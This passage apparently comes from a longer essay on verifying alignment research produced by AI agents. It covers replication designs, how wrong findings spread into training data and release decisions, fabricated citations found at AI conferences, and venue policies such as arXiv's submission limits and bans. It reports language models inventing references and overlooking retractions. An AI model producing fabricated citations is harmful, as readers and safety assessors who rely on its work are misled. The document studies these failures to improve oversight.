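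A lead needs no separate replication, since the small follow-up experiment will serve as one. Code that other people will build on needs to be rerun on a clean machine without the old results, then rebuilt by an agent that has seen only the description. A training method that the team wants to adopt needs to be tested with new seeds, with data that someone else has collected in a different way, and on the model it is meant for.

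A claim in an overall safety assessment needs replication with a different research design, because the other forms of replication would not expose a poor measure. Someone who knows the subject should write down what the original and new experiments would both have to assume, then choose the design. For the claim about objections, that might mean replacing multiple-choice questions with long conversations in which the user is sometimes right. If copies of one model run both experiments, the team should treat their agreement on how to interpret the results as little more than one opinion.

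The rerun should usually come first, whatever the use, because it takes little staff time and can help avoid replicating a number that the code never produced. The replicating agents should not see the original result or one another's work until they have finished.

### How to measure the agents' independence

An experiment could test how independent agents' replications are. Researchers would collect some alignment findings that specialists have already shown to be sound and some they have shown to be flawed, all published too recently for the models to have learned the answers. They would give each finding to five copies of one model, five models from different companies and five human researchers, all working separately. They would then measure how often members of the same group miss the same flaws.

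The organisers should report the correlation separately for errors in code, data, design and interpretation, because it probably differs between them. They would need roughly 130 flawed findings to tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5 if they compared only one pair in each group, and fewer if they compared all five members. Ye has also suggested showing failed attempts to laypeople, scientists in neighbouring fields and specialists, and recording who spots the error, to find out how many flaws only a few people would notice.

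If misses by agents from different companies had a correlation of about 0.1, five agents would be worth 3.6 independent ones, and a team could rely on repetition for much of its checking. At 0.7, the five would be worth only 1.3, and the team would do better to spend the money on a different design or a specialist's time.

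## Are wrong findings corrected in time?

Some flawed findings will get past any set of checks, and once a team publishes one, other researchers and their agents can build on it. A failed replication helps only the people who hear about it. A correction that comes a year late usually does little harm, because a bad lead or a weak method mostly wastes time. But if a developer uses the finding to decide whether a model is safe to release, a correction after the release may be too late.

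### From a preprint to a release decision

Suppose the team posts the misleading result about user objections, in which a training method seemed to help a model keep its correct answers but really made it stubborn, on arXiv, a site for preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review). Other researchers cite the paper. An agent finds it in a literature search and recommends the method. Newer models learn the claim from their training data and repeat it without looking it up. Finally, someone cites the method in a safety assessment as a reason to trust the next model.

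No one seems to have traced a wrong alignment finding all the way along this path, but there is evidence for parts of it.

| Step | Documented | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Unchecked AI writing reaches preprint sites and conferences | How many alignment preprints have wrong main claims |
| Citation | Researchers in other fields keep citing failed and retracted findings | How often this happens in alignment |
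| Agents' literature surveys | Agents choose experiments using surveys that other agents wrote | How often one wrong finding misleads several agents |
| Training data | Models have learned and repeated a nonsense phrase from a scanning error | Whether wrong findings make a model's research worse |
| Safety assessment | An assessment has relied partly on weak evidence | Whether a wrong published finding has ever decided a release |

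In Chen and colleagues' study, a wrong finding in the agents' shared survey would have reached all five agents at once, and agents already tend to converge on the best-known approaches. Models may also fail to notice that a paper is discredited. In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate, 30 times each, 217 papers that were retracted or had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned the problems. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and a current agent could look up each paper's status if told to.

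The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen when scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns of 1950s papers. Aaron Snoswell and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-3 and several later models would complete a sentence with it. A plausible false claim would be harder to spot, but training data may also include criticism of it, so nobody knows how often a model would repeat it as true.

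The evidence for the last step is even weaker. The staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report was poor, but it was the company's own evidence rather than a published finding, and METR agreed with the conclusion anyway.

### Fabricated references

Wrong conclusions in a literature are hard to count, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Fabricated references therefore give a rough idea of how much unchecked AI writing gets through review.

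GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, checked more than 4,000 papers from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference and found more than 100 invented citations in at least 53 of them (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Each of those 53 or more papers had passed at least three reviewers, whom NeurIPS had told to flag such citations. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), another check found over 50 invented citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, also a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had rated some of those papers 8 out of 10.

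Other fields show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fabrications at a large computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

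Fabrications are still a tiny share of all references. *GhostCite* (2026) checked about 2.2 million citations from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025 and flagged 2,530 as possibly invalid, or one in 870. Even so, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 alone contained 3,353 hallucinated citations. Most affected papers had only a few, so removing a few terrible papers would not solve the problem. If one of a paper's 40 references is false, a reader who looks up five has a one in eight chance of finding it. A program can look up all 40, but it needs to search real databases rather than rely on a language model's judgment. When *GhostCite* asked 13 language models whether citations were valid, they were right only 38% of the time on average.

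Some organisers now run such a search before publication. ACL, a leading language-processing conference, rejected many submissions in 2026 because reviewers had spotted non-existent references. The chairs then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers, had people confirm each problem, and rejected over 100 more papers for the same reason. The correction came in time because the chairs searched for a specific kind of error before a fixed deadline.

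Researchers disagree about whether a false reference discredits the rest of a paper. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it does not necessarily invalidate the content, since an author may have asked a model only to format a reference. But Thomas Dietterich of arXiv wrote, in a post that FlowingData (2026) reproduces, that clear evidence of unchecked AI output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about the NeurIPS case, describes the conference's leaders as undecided about whether to retract such papers or let authors correct them.

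One way to settle this would be to replicate the main claims of the 53 papers and of 53 similar papers with real references. Until someone does, a false reference is a good reason to check a paper more closely. There is still little reason to trust a paper because its references are real, since an agent can easily verify every citation and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### What happens after a finding fails

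Other sciences have better data on what researchers do once a finding is in doubt. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, 2021) examined findings that three large projects had tried to replicate, in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

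Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results. Surprising claims are also less likely to be true, and people like to cite them. Either way, a team should be especially careful with agent findings that everyone wants to use.

Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations of the original article by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was not statistically different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original study also cited the replication. Most of the citing authors probably didn't know about the replication.

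A retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a larger effect. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues estimated in 2012 that it reduces a paper's yearly citations by about 65%. But authors who cite a paper after its retraction rarely mention the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) found an acknowledgment in only 5.4% of 13,252 such passages in biomedical papers. Retraction is also slow. Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2013) found an average delay of 33 months across 2,047 retracted biomedical papers.

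These figures apply only partly to alignment. Many retractions involve misconduct, which takes time to investigate, while someone may find an honest bug in a small alignment experiment as soon as they rerun the code. The field is also small enough that researchers often know who is working on a problem, and readers can object publicly within hours of a forum post. So alignment researchers probably correct errors in code faster than psychologists correct failed findings.

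A preprint or forum post has no journal editor to issue a retraction. Authors can upload a new version of a preprint, as Chen and colleagues did when they dropped "reliably" from their title, but people who have read or copied the old version may not see the new one. A small field also has few people who can check a difficult interpretation, and they may share the same assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured how alignment researchers cite a finding after it fails.

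### Limits and bans

One way to keep errors out of the literature is to accept fewer papers. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people could write papers. Since October 1, a person may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three active at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small share of authors submit many poor papers and delay everyone else's.

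According to openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), the main preprint sites for biology and medicine had not yet seen a flood of submissions like that in some other fields, although AI-assisted submissions were increasing.

Conferences have also limited submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author up to five in 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about having too many papers to discuss, more mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions. ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field.

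| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | Two a month per submitter, since October 2026 |
| ICLR | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | 20 per author, one for new authors |
| STOC | About 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | Five per author |

The latest ICLR and STOC figures are for papers submitted after the new per-author limits took effect. STOC's organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and the public list shows 1,665. The totals might have been higher without the limits, but limiting each author does little to reduce the total when many more people are submitting.

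Submission limits also keep out sound work. Suppose a team's agents write 100 papers, half of them sound, and the team may submit 20. If it picks them at random, it submits 10 sound papers and 10 flawed ones, leaving 40 sound papers unpublished. If it picks from papers approved by a reader like the one in the earlier example, it submits about 15 sound papers and 5 flawed ones, leaving about 35 sound papers unpublished. A limit therefore improves quality only if the team can tell its good papers from its bad ones.

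Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's rule applies to everyone although a small group causes the trouble. The rule counts only the person who submits a paper, so members of a group that churns out papers can take turns submitting, while a careful lab with three finished papers has to wait. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, which discourages people from sharing early or negative results. This last objection is especially relevant to alignment research, because a record of failed attempts can keep other agents from repeating them.

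In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as non-existent references and leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, an author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will take them, as Tay explains. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Even if arXiv could, the rule would not catch a paper that has a wrong conclusion but none of these signs.

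Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on its companion, the Alignment Forum. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators ruled that people who use AI to write must add significant value, vouch for everything in the result and leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand. As a rough guide, they asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words. For a 5,000-word post, that is 100 minutes, which is enough to read the post several times but not to replicate an experiment.

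### Making authors explain their work

STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and why the result is interesting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare slides, but require at least one author to appear and present. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC will consider exceptions to its rules if an author gives a reason.

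Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, so reviewers will probably use them mainly when they doubt that a paper's authors understand it. The requirement could help an alignment team because a person who has to explain an agent's result must first work through the agent's private shorthand. The explanation could also expose a missing step. But people can sincerely explain a wrong result or explain a correct one poorly.

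The time spent on explanations depends on how many outputs need one. The earlier team of three reviewers had 60 reading hours a week, enough for 37 outputs. If each explanation took four hours to prepare, explaining all 37 would take 148 hours. A team could reasonably require an explanation for each claim in a safety assessment but not for every lead.

### Labels, logs and registries

Several conferences now ask authors to state how they used AI. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires an AI Use Statement in every paper, even if the authors used no AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for 2026. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, explain that the conference will now allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility.

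Requiring disclosure of AI use excludes less sound work than banning AI-generated research. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, notes that AI tools increasingly do almost all the work on papers as good as those at major theory conferences, and a ban would exclude those papers.

A statement that AI wrote a paper is little help in judging whether the paper is right. For triage, a more useful label would list the checks that an output has passed, who or what ran them, and what nobody has checked. The label should stay with the claim, so that someone who finds the claim in a survey a year later can see that the team accepted it only as a lead. A team that already keeps records could write the label in a few minutes. Honest authors might suffer, though, if readers distrust any paper whose authors disclose heavy AI use.

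Publishing the logs lets readers check the label. Avasthi argues that real research leaves a trail of data, code and earlier versions, which is easy to attach and hard to fake at scale. Readers can also see from the logs how many attempts preceded the best score, and Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer detected faults much better when it had the logs. But agents can produce more logs than anyone will read, and test questions in published logs may end up in training data. Failed attempts would also overwhelm a site where thin papers are already a complaint, so a searchable database would be a better place for them than separate preprints.

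Most of these schemes have no way to tell people when a finding's status changes. A registry could give each claim an entry listing its evidence, its assumptions, any replications and the works that depend on it. If the claim about user objections failed, the registry could immediately list every survey and assessment that used it. It could also show that ten supposedly separate papers share an assumption.

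Registering 37 outputs a week at ten minutes each would take about six hours, a tenth of the team's reading time. Keeping the entries up to date would take longer, and someone would have to decide what counts as a failure when experts disagree. An old entry with no objections might also look like a confirmed finding even if nobody had tried to replicate it. Starting with the claims that safety assessments depend on would make sense, because there are fewer of them and mistakes in them matter most.

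### Will the correction come before the decision?

Scientists have a good record of correcting wrong claims that they can keep testing, and AI could speed this up. GPTZero could check thousands of papers for one kind of error, and Axiom's agents took 24 days to expose errors in a proof that mathematicians had relied on for decades. A team could have each new model recheck the alignment literature, so that better agents catch the mistakes of earlier ones. If checking keeps getting easier, corrections might keep up with the large number of new papers.

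Unlike most science, a release decision has a deadline. Suppose a developer relies on a set of findings six months after publication, and each remaining error is equally likely to be corrected in any given month. If correction took 33 months on average, as retraction did in biomedicine, about 83% of the errors would still be uncorrected. Reducing that to 5% would require an average of two months. Correction also works least well for judgements about what a test reveals, because there are few safe ways to check them.

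A developer could wait until a finding has been public for several months before relying on it, but the findings most relevant to a new model are usually the newest. For those, the developer would do better to pay for a replication with a different design before the decision than to hope someone else finds any error.

Researchers could measure how quickly errors in alignment research are corrected by taking a random sample of findings from the past few years and having specialists recheck them all. Counting only errors that someone has already found would make correction look too fast. For each wrong finding, they would record when it appeared, when someone first gave a convincing objection, when a survey or safety assessment first used it, and whether later work that used the finding mentioned the objection. They should report errors in code separately from errors in interpretation.

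An experiment could test the steps that involve agents. A team would plant false findings in a closed research library, let agents use it for new projects, and later mark those findings as wrong. It would then count how many agents had relied on the false findings, how many noticed the correction, and how many also withdrew the conclusions they had based on those findings. If specialists and agents caught nearly all the errors within weeks, including errors of interpretation, a developer could accept a higher false pass rate at the start. If agents removed a false finding but kept conclusions that depended on it, correcting individual papers faster would not be enough to protect a safety assessment.
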